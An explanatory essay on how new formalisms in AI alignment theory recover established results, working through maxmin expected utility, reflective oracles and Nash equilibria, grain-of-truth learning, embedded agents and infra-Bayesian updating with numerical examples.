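# Recovering established results as special cases: a test for new formalisms in AI alignment theory

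## What does it mean for a new formalism to recover an established result?

Alignment theorists study how to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Much of their work consists of building formalisms, which are sets of mathematical definitions meant to capture how an agent believes, decides or interacts with other agents. A new formalism often comes with a proof that it agrees with accepted theory in cases the theory already covers. Such a proof, called a recovery, shows that the formalism gives an established result when it is restricted to a special case or taken to a limit.

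Economics provides a small example of such a recovery. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each colour, and subjects know nothing about the mix in urn B. A subject wins $100 by correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. Subjects are typically indifferent between red and black within either urn, yet they prefer any bet on urn A to any bet on urn B. No single probability distribution fits these preferences. Preferring a bet on black from A to a bet on black from B implies that black has a probability below one half in B. The same reasoning puts red below one half, but the two probabilities must add up to one.

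Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, let the subject hold a set of distributions in place of a single one. Call the set C, and require it to be closed and convex. The value of an act f is then

J(f) = min { E_P[u(f)] : P in C },

the lowest expected utility that f has under any distribution in the set, and the agent picks the act for which this lowest value is highest. Suppose that for urn B the set contains every probability of black from 0.4 to 0.6, and measure utility in dollars. A bet on black from B is worth 40, a bet on red from B is also worth 40, and either bet on urn A is worth 50, which is the pattern Ellsberg described. Now shrink the interval to the single value 0.5. The minimum over one number is that number, so J(f) becomes E_P[u(f)], all four bets are worth 50, and the rule is ordinary expected utility.

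Classical expected utility can also be recovered through the axioms. Its independence axiom requires that an agent who prefers f to g also prefer a mixture of f with any third act h to the same mixture of g with h. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep the axiom only for constant h, meaning acts that give the same lottery in every state, because mixing with a varying act can work as a hedge. Restoring the full axiom reduces C to a single distribution, unless the agent is indifferent among all acts.

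### The general form and its model in physics

A recovery consists of a new theory, an old result, a restriction or limit, and a proof that the new theory yields the old result under that restriction or limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* credits Thomas Nickles with the schema O(T₁) → T₂, where T₁ is the new theory, T₂ is the old one, O is a set of operations such as taking a limit, and the arrow is any mathematical derivation, including approximations. Nickles added that the operations must make physical sense. If a derivation sends a constant of nature to zero, for example, someone must be able to explain what that limit describes, even if the algebra comes out right. The natural counterpart for a theory of agents is that the restriction should pick out a recognisable kind of agent or problem. The one-member set meets this condition because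 it describes an agent with enough information to settle on one prior.

The standard physical example is special relativity. A body with rest mass m₀ and speed v has momentum p = γm₀v, where γ = 1/√(1 − (v/c)²) and c is the speed of light. Newton's formula is p = m₀v, so the two differ only by the factor γ. As a series,

γ = 1 + ½(v/c)² + ⅜(v/c)⁴ + …

and as v/c goes to zero every term after the 1 vanishes and Newton's formula remains. The series also gives the size of the error at any actual speed. At a tenth of the speed of light Newton's momentum is too low by about half a percent; at the Earth's orbital speed, roughly 30 kilometres a second, it is too low by about five parts in a billion. Relativity therefore explains why Newton's formula worked so well, and also where it stops working.

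A new theory's solutions do not always approach the old theory's solutions in the limit. Robert Batterman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* (2001), illustrates this with two quadratic equations. As ε shrinks to zero, the roots of x² + x − 9ε = 0 smoothly approach 0 and −1, which are the roots at ε = 0. The equation εx² + x − 9 = 0 has two roots for every small positive ε but only one, x = 9, at ε = 0, because the other root goes to minus infinity. Batterman calls such a limit singular and holds that singular limits are far more common between physical theories than smooth ones. Others reply that, in phase transitions, the behaviour at the limit already appears approximately before the limit is reached. Whoever is right about physics, the second equation shows that setting a parameter to zero can recover the old equation even when some of the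 new theory's solutions do not approach the old ones.

### Why theorists of agency lean on the test

Recovering an old theory's results helps physicists in at least two ways. While they are building a new theory, the successes of the old one limit what the new one can look like. Afterwards, the recovery helps the new theory win acceptance, as it did when Maxwell's electromagnetic theory of light reproduced the successful predictions of optics. But physicists can also run experiments, which theorists of agency mostly cannot do.

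*Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) discusses the awkward position of the field it is named after, the branch of alignment research that looks for a mathematical theory of what agents are and how they reason. In the classical picture of science that Altair sketches, correct predictions of new observations validate a theory. In the classical picture of mathematics, one derives theorems from axioms that need not reflect anything real. Theorists of agency want their axioms to reflect something real, but many of the agents they define have unlimited computing power or know every logical consequence of their beliefs, so nobody can build one and watch what it does.

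Critics object that a theory that can't be tested by experiment can end up describing nothing that exists, and some compare the field to string theory. Defenders reply that they study idealised agents as a means to a theory of agency that makes testable predictions about present and near-future systems. Until the field has such predictions, agreement with established theory is one of the few outside checks available, which is probably why so many of its papers include such a check.

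Unlike the check in physics on which it is modeled, this check can often be settled by mathematics alone. In *Reduction as an A Posteriori Relation*, Rosaler argues that comparing the mathematics of two physical theories does not generally settle whether the new one covers everything the old one describes well. The two structures usually match only approximately, and whether the match is close enough depends on where, and how precisely, the old theory succeeds. He allows an exception when the old theory is strictly a special case of the new one, because coverage then follows from the mathematics. Rosaler finds few if any such cases among the physical theories of interest, but they are easy to find among theories of agency, and the one-member set is an example.

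Recoveries in agency theory can be cleaner than those in physics, but they may give a new formalism less support, because recovering an old theory passes on only the support that theory already had. Newtonian mechanics had been tested by measurement for two centuries when relativity recovered it. Expected utility, as a standard of rational choice, rests largely on axioms that people find compelling, and Ellsberg's subjects violated its predictions.

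### Egan's law

In alignment circles this requirement is informally called Egan's law, after the line "it all adds up to normality" in Greg Egan's 1992 novel *Quarantine*. A new theory, however strange, has to reproduce the old one wherever the old one worked. For example, the planets' orbits did not change when Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, so Einstein's theory had to match Newton's predictions wherever those were accurate.

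The requirement that a new formalism recover established results is less precise than it sounds. Strictly, a new theory has to account for past observations, but it may reject past explanations of them. For example, a straight stick looks bent in water, and optics has to explain why it looks bent without accepting that it is. For theories of agency, it is less clear what should count as an observation. Theorists mostly use accepted theorems and classical theory's answers to ordinary problems, and some of those could turn out to be mistaken, like the belief that the stick is bent.

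John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, asked in 2020 whether there is a theorem behind the slogan. Suppose someone finds a pattern in data that is very unlikely to arise by chance, or that lets them compress the data significantly. Any adequate model trivially has to predict the pattern. Wentworth wanted to know which patterns impose further constraints on every adequate model, such as approximate conditional independence between some of its variables. One respondent answered that no general guarantee exists, since one can construct perverse programs that break any such rule, but that one can expect simple properties to carry over with high probability. Wentworth later offered his own correspondence theorem, and theorists still dispute whether new theories must contain old ones.

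### The classical theories

The old results that alignment theorists most often try to recover come from probability theory, economics and the theory of computation.

Bayesian conditioning is a rule for changing beliefs in response to evidence. An agent who starts with probability P(H) for a hypothesis and then learns E moves to

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / P(E).

A coin is equally likely to be fair or double-headed. If it lands heads on the first toss, the probability that it is double-headed rises from 1/2 to (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3. A second head raises it to 4/5.

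An agent that maximizes expected utility values each act a at Σ P(s) u(a, s), summed over the possible states s, where P(s) is the probability it assigns to s. It then picks the act with the highest value. Suppose the agent thinks the chance of rain is 30 percent. Taking an umbrella guarantees a utility of 8, while going without gives 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Going without has an expected utility of 7, so the agent takes the umbrella. Only the relative spacing of the utilities matters, so adding the same constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes no choice.

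With several agents, each one's best act depends on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. In a game from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), Ann chooses u or d, Bob chooses l or r, and each gets 1 if the outcome is (u, l) or (d, r) and 0 otherwise. Both of those outcomes are equilibria, since a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Choosing by fair coin toss is also an equilibrium if both players do it, because each then expects 1/2 whatever they do. In some games, every equilibrium involves randomising. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side, so the only equilibrium has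 both players choosing each side with probability 1/2.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is a view about which probabilities belong in the expected-utility sum: the agent should pick the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. One common notation for the value of an act is Σ P(o | do(a)) u(o), where the sum runs over outcomes o and do(a) means bringing a about without changing anything that a does not affect. Suppose that storms follow a low barometer reading half the time and a high reading one time in ten, and that the needle now reads low. A sailor could push the needle up by hand, but this would not change the air pressure. The chance of a storm would stay at one half, so the push has no value under CDT, even though storms follow high readings less often.

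Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, is Bayesian conditioning with a particular prior. The hypotheses are all the programs that a universal computer can run, and a program ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more. To predict the next symbol in a sequence, one discards every program whose output conflicts with the data so far, then adds up the weights of the remaining programs that output each possible next symbol. Suppose only two programs remain after 010101, a 10-bit program that alternates forever and a 20-bit program that prints 010101 and then only 1s. Their weights are in the ratio 1,024 to 1, so the next symbol is 0 with probability of about 0.999. When all programs are included, no algorithm can compute the sum exactly, because it would have to determine which programs ever print another symbol.

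Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an agent that adds actions and rewards to Solomonoff's prior. Its hypotheses are programs that take in the agent's actions and return observations and rewards, again with weights of 2^−ℓ. At every step, AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward up to some horizon, assuming it will choose the same way at each later step. For example, suppose AIXI has ten pulls on two levers, and only two equally long programs remain. In one program, the left lever always gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. In the other, the rewards are reversed. The first pull has an expected reward of 1/2 and reveals which program is running, so AIXI can get 1 from each of the remaining nine pulls, for an expected total of 9.5. AIXI is incomputable, so the environments it considers don't include a world that contains a second AIXI. This is a serious gap when agents have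 to reason about one another.

### Two separate questions

A claim to have recovered one of these theories needs a proof that states the restriction under which the recovery holds and whether the old result comes back exactly, only in a limit, or only in its mathematical form. How strongly the recovery supports the new theory is a separate question, as the urn example shows. If we replace the minimum in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with a maximum, the agent values each bet at its highest expected utility over the set. On a one-member set, this rule also becomes ordinary expected utility, by the same one-line proof. On the larger set, it values the bets on urn B at 60 and those on urn A at 50, so it recommends the opposite of what Ellsberg's subjects choose. Both rules recover expected utility, so the recovery cannot be a reason to prefer the cautious rule to the optimistic one.

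## How do reflective oracles yield Nash equilibria?

In matching pennies, the only equilibrium has both players choosing at random. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a problem that arises when the players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each uses the other's source code to predict its move correctly. Suppose the first program wins if the coins match. If it shows heads, the second predicts this and shows tails. But the first predicts that as well and shows tails, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming tails leads to the same kind of contradiction.

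If two programs each predict the other by running it, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. A halting oracle, a hypothetical device that reports whether any ordinary program eventually stops, doesn't solve this problem because it can't in general predict programs that use the oracle themselves. The game theorist Ken Binmore noted in 1987 that a universal machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while it is also playing the game.

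Classical game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomise. But it also treats players as special objects, since every game comes with an explicit list of them. Real players are physical objects, just as rocks and clouds are, and an agent has to find them in its environment. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted an agent that reasons about its opponents the same way it reasons about everything else, but still plays as game theory prescribes.

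### The oracle and the liar machine

In the theory of computation, an oracle is a black box that a program can query in a single step. Fallenstein and colleagues' oracle O takes a program M and a rational number p between 0 and 1, and returns either 0 or 1. Roughly, the question is whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program M can flip coins, and it can also query O. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every p and every M that is certain to stop with an output of 0 or 1:

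- if P(M = 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty;
- if P(M = 1) < p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

When P(M = 1) is exactly p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer at random with any probabilities. Its answers to separate calls are independent, even when the question is the same.

This freedom to randomise prevents a paradox. Consider the program M = 1 − O(M, 0.5), which queries the oracle about its own output and then outputs the opposite. Let q be the probability that the oracle returns 1 to this query, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below one half, M would output 1 more than half of the time, and the first condition would require q to be 1. If q were above one half, the second condition would require q to be 0. So q must be 1/2. M then outputs 1 exactly half of the time, which is the case in which the oracle may randomise.

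Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets the two conditions on all queries at once. They also prove a stronger version, in which one can fix the oracle's answers to some queries in advance and still make it reflective on all the others.

### One agent

Suppose an agent A is part of an environment W, and both are programs with access to O. W can represent A's uncertainty about the world by drawing a hypothesis according to A's probabilities and then running it. A second program, W_A(a), gives the outcome of replacing A's output with the action a. The two programs must agree when a is the action A actually takes. A CDT agent chooses a to maximise the expected utility of W_A(a), with utilities between 0 and 1.

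The agent can't estimate these expected utilities by running W_A many times, because the environment may contain other agents that are doing the same thing. Instead, Fallenstein and colleagues define a program E. For an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, E runs W_A on each of them and then outputs 1 with probability

[u(W_A(1)) − u(W_A(0)) + 1] / 2.

E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent's whole decision procedure is then A = O(E, 1/2). On this query, a reflective oracle returns 1 if action 1 is better and 0 if action 0 is better, and may return either if they are equally good. Conversely, an oracle that always answers with a best action meets the two conditions on this query. This equivalence is the paper's Theorem 3.1.

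For example, suppose the agent gets $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1. Dividing by 20 gives utilities of 1 and 0.75, so E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This is below one half, so the oracle must return 0, and the agent takes the $20. An agent with more actions can compare the first two, then compare the winner with each remaining action in turn. The agent always halts because it makes only a few oracle calls and never runs E, so other agents' environments can safely include it.

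### Several agents

Now let the environment contain n agents, and let a program F turn their actions into an outcome. For agent i, the program W_i(a) sets that agent's action to a and lets the other agents run as usual. Each agent has a comparison program E_i and outputs O(E_i, 1/2). These definitions are circular, since E_1 refers to the second agent, whose program refers to E_2, which refers back to the first agent. Kleene's recursion theorem permits this circularity because it lets programs refer to their own and each other's source code.

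Let s_i be the probability that player i chooses action 1. By Theorem 4.1, the probabilities s_1, …, s_n form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the n queries (E_i, 1/2). In a Nash equilibrium, every player gives positive probability only to actions that are best against the others' strategies. By Theorem 3.1, this holds for player i exactly when the oracle is reflective on the query (E_i, 1/2).

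In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads. The first player wins with probability s₂ by showing heads and with probability 1 − s₂ by showing tails, so

P(E₁ = 1) = [s₂ − (1 − s₂) + 1] / 2 = s₂.

The second player wins when the coins differ, so the same calculation gives P(E₂ = 1) = 1 − s₁. If s₂ were above 1/2, the oracle would have to return 1 to the first player, so s₁ would be 1. Then P(E₂ = 1) would be 0, and s₂ would have to be 0, a contradiction. If s₂ were below 1/2, s₁ would be 0 and s₂ would have to be 1, again a contradiction. So s₂ is 1/2, and a similar argument shows that s₁ is too. Together the players form a liar machine, since the first tries to match the second, who tries to differ, and the oracle resolves the conflict as before.

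Other games have several solutions. Consider the game from the previous section where Ann and Bob each get 1 only at (u, l) or (d, r), and let action 1 be u for Ann and l for Bob. Each player's comparison program then outputs 1 with the same probability that the other player chooses action 1. The oracle's conditions hold when both probabilities are 1, when both are 0 and when both are 1/2, which are the game's three equilibria. Every equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs corresponds to some reflective oracle, because one can fix the oracle's answers to the players' queries at the equilibrium probabilities and then use the stronger existence theorem to fill in the rest.

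### From equilibria back to oracles

Nash equilibria can also be used to construct reflective oracles. Theorem 5.1 covers finite sets of queries that are closed, meaning that programs in the set make only queries that are also in the set, and bounded, meaning that no program calls the oracle more than B times, for some fixed B. For a set of n such queries, Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n(2B + 1) players in which every equilibrium gives an oracle that is reflective on the set.

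The liar machine involves one query and one call, so its game has three players: a main player, a copy and an auxiliary player. Each chooses 0 or 1. The main player chooses 1 with probability x, which represents the probability that the oracle returns 1. Its payoff for choosing 0 is 0.5. Its payoff for choosing 1 is 1 if the copy chooses 0, and 0 if the copy chooses 1. If the copy also chooses 1 with probability x, the main player's expected payoff for choosing 1 is 1 − x, which is the probability that the liar machine outputs 1. The main player therefore compares that probability with 0.5, as a reflective oracle should, and in equilibrium x is 1/2.

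The copy is necessary because a player's payoff can depend on its action but not on the probability of choosing that action. If the main player's payoff for choosing 1 depended on its own action instead of the copy's, that payoff would always be 0, and the main player would always choose 0. The liar machine would then always output 1, and the oracle would be wrong about it.

The auxiliary player keeps the copy's probability equal to the main player's. The copy gets a utility of 1 for matching the auxiliary player, and the auxiliary player gets a utility of 1 when it matches the main player and the copy does not. If the copy chose 1 more often than the main player, the auxiliary player would do best by choosing 0. The copy would then switch to 0 as well, which contradicts the assumption that it chose 1 more often. The copy cannot choose 1 less often than the main player for the same reason.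 Larger sets of queries need more copies, which act as independent samples of the oracle's answers. For these sets, the existence of a reflective oracle follows from Nash's theorem, and any algorithm that computes equilibria will find one.

### How surprising is the recovery?

The agents play an exact Nash equilibrium. This isn't very surprising, because the definition of a reflective oracle already has the form of an equilibrium condition. In equilibrium, a player always picks the better of two actions and randomises only if they are equally good. A reflective oracle likewise gives a definite answer when the probability is above or below p, and randomises only if it equals p. The program E translates one condition into the other.

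The existence proofs are also closely related. In 1950 John Nash used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. His proof maps each profile of strategies to the set of best responses to it, and an equilibrium is a profile that belongs to its own set. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem. In their proof, a candidate assigns a probability to every oracle answer and to every program's output. The proof maps each candidate to a set of corrected candidates, in which the oracle's answers fit the original candidate's output probabilities and each output probability fits the program's next step of computation. A candidate that belongs to its own set gives a reflective oracle.

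Two further assumptions lead specifically to Nash equilibria. The first is that calls to the oracle are independent, which makes the players' random choices independent, as Nash equilibrium requires. If a single random draw fixed all of the oracle's answers, the players' actions could be correlated. The second is that W_i(a) changes player i's action without changing the other players' behaviour, which is how CDT evaluates actions. If players treated their own actions as evidence about what the others will do, mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, even though each player does better by defecting whatever the other does.

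The construction still adds to classical game theory, because the agent runs the same program whether its environment contains no other agents or a hundred, without being told which parts of the environment are players. Nash's theorem provides an equilibrium for one game at a time, while a single reflective oracle works for every environment that programs with access to it can describe. The equilibrium condition also has independent support from decision theory. Fallenstein and colleagues compare it with self-ratification, which James Joyce and Allan Gibbard discuss as an addition to CDT. An act meets this condition if it still has the best causal effects after the agent treats its choice of that act as evidence. If the players in matching pennies predict each other accurately, choosing heads is evidence that the opponent has predicted heads, so heads fails the condition, but flipping a coin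 satisfies it.

The construction doesn't explain how players come to agree on an equilibrium. Suppose Ann uses an oracle that corresponds to (u, l) and Bob uses one that corresponds to (d, r). Both oracles are reflective, but Ann chooses u, Bob chooses r, and both get nothing. This can't happen in the original construction, because everyone shares one oracle, which selects the equilibrium and makes the players' beliefs about each other correct. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to see what could justify it. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture, or for the parts of a single mind. Classical game theory also doesn't explain why players would settle on one equilibrium when there are several.

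### Learning to play an equilibrium

Players may reach a Nash equilibrium by learning what to expect from each other. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game, where each player knows its own payoffs and sees everyone's past actions. They proved that play converges to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy, if every player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. This condition is called a grain of truth.

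The condition is easy to meet in small examples. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) considers a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player expects the other to cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and to defect from then on. The best response to any such belief is another strategy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. If the set of strategies also includes tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then repeats the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside the set. Adding that response would change the players' beliefs and therefore their best responses, which might again fall outside. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs over the set.

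AIXI fails this requirement because it can't model a second AIXI. In 2015 Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor addressed this problem by developing versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI that use a reflective oracle. According to *New papers on reflective oracles and agents*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), both can run on a machine with access to the oracle, so they can model environments that contain reasoners as powerful as themselves.

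Leike and colleagues use this idea to solve the grain of truth problem. They list all the probabilistic programs that can query a given reflective oracle. Some of these programs may run forever without an output, so their output probabilities can add up to less than one. The oracle is used to assign the missing probability. A binary search finds the value of p at which the oracle's answers switch from 1 to 0, and this value becomes the completed probability that the program outputs 1. A program's completion is the same for every program that queries the oracle about it.

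A Bayesian mixture of all the environments on the list can then be computed with the oracle, so the mixture is on the list too. The best policy in any listed environment is also computable with the oracle, as in the one-shot case. After each history, a program compares the long-run values of the two available actions, and the agent asks the oracle whether this program outputs 1 with probability above one half. The list therefore includes environments in which other Bayesian agents use the same list. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the same result and proofs that the shorter paper leaves out.

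This recovery is less predictable than the one-shot result. The set contains every computable strategy, including tit-for-tat, and the players don't start out knowing which strategies they face. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, found that the 2016 paper had not stated or proved the result entirely correctly for Kalai and Lehrer's setting. They filled the gap by constructing a mixed strategy that belongs to the set and gives each strategy in the set at least a fixed fraction of its own probability. If every player expects every opponent to follow this mixture and responds optimally, play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium. They also dropped the earlier paper's requirement that each player know the others are Bayesian.

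In repeated matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability. Wyeth and colleagues find this particularly surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response. Theorems by Nachbar and by Foster and Young rule out such convergence, but only under assumptions that don't hold for this set of strategies.

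No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable, meaning that some program produces a sequence of guesses that converges to the oracle's answers. Their algorithm searches through partial oracles that answer only the first k queries, to a precision of 2^−k. It can check in finite time whether a partial oracle meets a version of the two conditions, and it backtracks whenever it can't extend the current one. Nobody can tell at a given stage how close the guesses are to the oracle's answers.

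### When the players don't know the game

Bayesian players may never reach an equilibrium if they also have to learn the rules and payoffs. Leike and colleagues show this with another version of matching pennies, where neither player knows what game it is playing or that it has an opponent. The first player repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the time. The first could win every round by always showing heads, and the second could do so by learning the sequence and showing the opposite. But with suitable priors, each player is almost certain that any departure from its current behaviour would bring it zero reward forever. Continuing that behaviour is then Bayes-optimal, so neither player ever collects the evidence that would correct its belief. Both players have a grain of truth, so that condition doesn't guarantee an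 equilibrium in this setting.

Thompson sampling solves this problem. A player that uses it periodically draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. This makes the player try actions that a Bayes-optimal player might avoid. If all players use Thompson sampling over the set of environments described above, then in any computable game, for every ε, the probability that a given player is within ε of its best response tends to 1. The players may still respond badly in situations that never arise, because they need not learn what would happen in them. For the players informed of each other's strategies from the start, Leike and colleagues prove that there are optimal strategies that are best responses even in those situations.

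Recovering approximate Nash equilibria in unknown games therefore requires giving up strict Bayes-optimality, itself one of the classical standards. The players and their environment must still share an oracle.

### Agents that also predict themselves

The agents discussed so far predict their environment and treat their own action as a separate input. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls such agents decoupled and studies embedded agents, which have beliefs about whole universes that include their own behaviour. When an embedded agent considers an action, it updates on taking that action, which can change what it expects from agents that resemble it. This amounts to evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good an outcome one would expect on learning that one had performed it.

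Meulemans and colleagues start from Kalai and Lehrer's results in analyzing decoupled Bayesian agents with a grain of truth. Play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium in repeated games where everyone sees all actions. In general games, where players have private observations and may not know the payoffs, play is only guaranteed to converge to an approximate subjective correlated equilibrium. Each player responds optimally to its own beliefs, which match what it observes but may be wrong about actions it never tries. The players' actions can also be correlated, because their private histories are.

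Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents converge to a different solution concept, an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, in repeated games, and to a correlated version of it in general games. In this equilibrium, each agent responds optimally to its beliefs about the universe, including any beliefs that link its own action to the actions of others, and these beliefs approximately match what it observes. Under additional conditions, agents in repeated games also approach an embedded equilibrium, the counterpart of a Nash equilibrium that takes into account the agents' true similarities. These results again require a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues provide one with a new construction, the Reflective Universal Inductor, which can make predictions about universes whose agents use the same inductor.

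A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how the two kinds of agent differ. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Two identical embedded agents care only about the current round. Each starts with probability α that the other is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise takes the other's strategy to be an independent draw from the same prior. Let m be the prior probability that a strategy drawn in this way would defect in every round so far against an opponent that did the same. Two copies produce such a history with probability m, while two independent strategies produce it with probability m². If α is 0.1 and m has fallen to 0.1, the probability that the other agent is a copy has risen to

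(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.53.

With these payoffs, an embedded agent does better by cooperating once this probability exceeds one half. The two agents defect until then and cooperate in every later round.

Two copies of Fallenstein and colleagues' agent would defect in the same game. If action 1 is cooperation and the payoffs are divided by 3 to give utilities between 0 and 1, cooperation is worth exactly 1/3 less than defection, whatever the other player's probability of cooperating. The comparison program therefore outputs 1 with probability 1/3, and any reflective oracle has to return 0. It makes no difference that the agents are identical, because W_i(a) holds the other player's behaviour fixed.

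The outcome for embedded agents depends on their prior, much as the outcome for Ann and Bob depends on the oracle. Meulemans and colleagues defend a positive α by arguing that a prior that favours simplicity should give extra weight to a universe with two identical agents, because it has a shorter description than one with two different agents. The agents eventually start cooperating only if α exceeds m∞/(1 + m∞), where m∞ is the prior probability of a strategy that defects forever against an opponent that does the same. If α is zero, both agents defect in every round, as in the Nash equilibrium.

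## How does infra-Bayesianism contain Bayesian updating and maxmin expected utility?

The convergence results in the previous section all require a grain of truth, meaning that each agent's prior must give some weight to its actual environment. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to avoid this condition. It is a theory of how an agent should learn and act when none of its hypotheses describes its environment exactly.

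An agent that runs on a computer is part of the world it is trying to predict, and simulating that world would take far more computation than the agent has. The world may also contain other agents more complex than this one. So the true environment can't be among the hypotheses the agent can compute with. Learning theorists call this the nonrealizable setting.

For any predictor, some environments are certain to defeat it. Given any prior over sequences of bits, we can construct a sequence in which each new bit is 1 if the prior, given the bits so far, assigns 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. An agent that bets on whichever bit the prior rates as more likely then always loses. An opponent in matching pennies who could run the agent's code would produce this kind of sequence. Classical theory offers few guarantees in such cases. For Bayesian prediction, the best result Kosoy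 and Appel found assumes that the world's statistics stabilize in the long run, and they found little for agents that also act.

Kosoy and Appel address this by letting a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Suppose every even-numbered bit of a sequence is 0 and the odd-numbered bits come from a source too complex to model. The hypothesis "every even-numbered bit is 0" corresponds to the set of all probability distributions that make those bits 0 with certainty. This set is closed and convex, so it is a credal set, like the sets in Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility rule, which the agent also uses. A $1 bet that the next even-numbered bit is 0 is worth $1 under every distribution in the set, while any bet on an odd-numbered bit is worth nothing under at least one of them. The agent can win every bet on the even-numbered bits without learning what produces the odd-numbered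 ones.

### Planning before an observation and choosing after it

Credal sets are harder to update than single distributions. Kosoy and Appel show this with an agent that sees the result of a fair coin flip, says "heads" or "tails", and gets a reward. The agent is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for which one it is in. In COPY, it gets 1 if it names the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads", and if the coin lands tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says.

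Before the flip, the agent can choose among four policies with the following expected rewards:

| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is always to say "tails", which guarantees 0.5.

Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent updates in the obvious way, conditioning each environment's distribution on heads separately and then applying the maxmin rule again. Saying "heads" is now worth 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" is worth 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent is indifferent between them, although its plan clearly favoured "tails".

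A small change to the rewards makes the agent contradict its plan instead of being indifferent. One reader of Kosoy and Appel's work suggested paying 0.1 for saying "heads" when the coin lands heads in REVERSE HEADS. Matching the coin then guarantees 0.3, still less than 0.5. But once the agent has seen heads and updated each environment separately, the worst case is 0.1 for saying "heads" and 0 for saying "tails", so it abandons its plan and says "heads".

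Letting the agent randomise doesn't help either. With the original rewards, the best randomised plan is to say "tails" after tails and "heads" with probability 1/4 after heads, which guarantees 0.625. If the agent instead updates separately after seeing heads, it says "heads" with probability 1/2.

An agent is dynamically consistent if, after an observation, it still prefers what it had planned to do on seeing it. A Bayesian with a single prior is dynamically consistent on such problems because its expected reward is the sum of a heads term and a tails term, and the best choice after heads doesn't depend on the tails term. The maxmin rule takes the minimum of the whole sum across environments, and which environment is worst depends on both terms. In this example, COPY is the better environment on the tails branch, where an agent that says "tails" gets a reward of 1, compared with only 0.5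 in REVERSE HEADS. An agent that has forgotten the tails branch after seeing heads ignores this difference.

### Infradistributions

Kosoy and Appel therefore attach a number to each distribution to record the value from branches that the agent did not observe. An infradistribution H is a set of pairs (m, b). In each pair that matters for the minimum, m is a measure, meaning a probability distribution multiplied by some factor, and b is a number that is at least 0. For a function f that gives every outcome a utility between 0 and 1, let m(f) be the sum of m(x)f(x) over the outcomes x. The value of f is then

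h(f) = min { m(f) + b : (m, b) in H }.

In the coin example, each environment gives heads a probability of 1/2. If the agent would have said "tails" after tails, that branch contributes b = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and b = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. After heads, saying "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is worth 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst cases are 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", as in the original plan.

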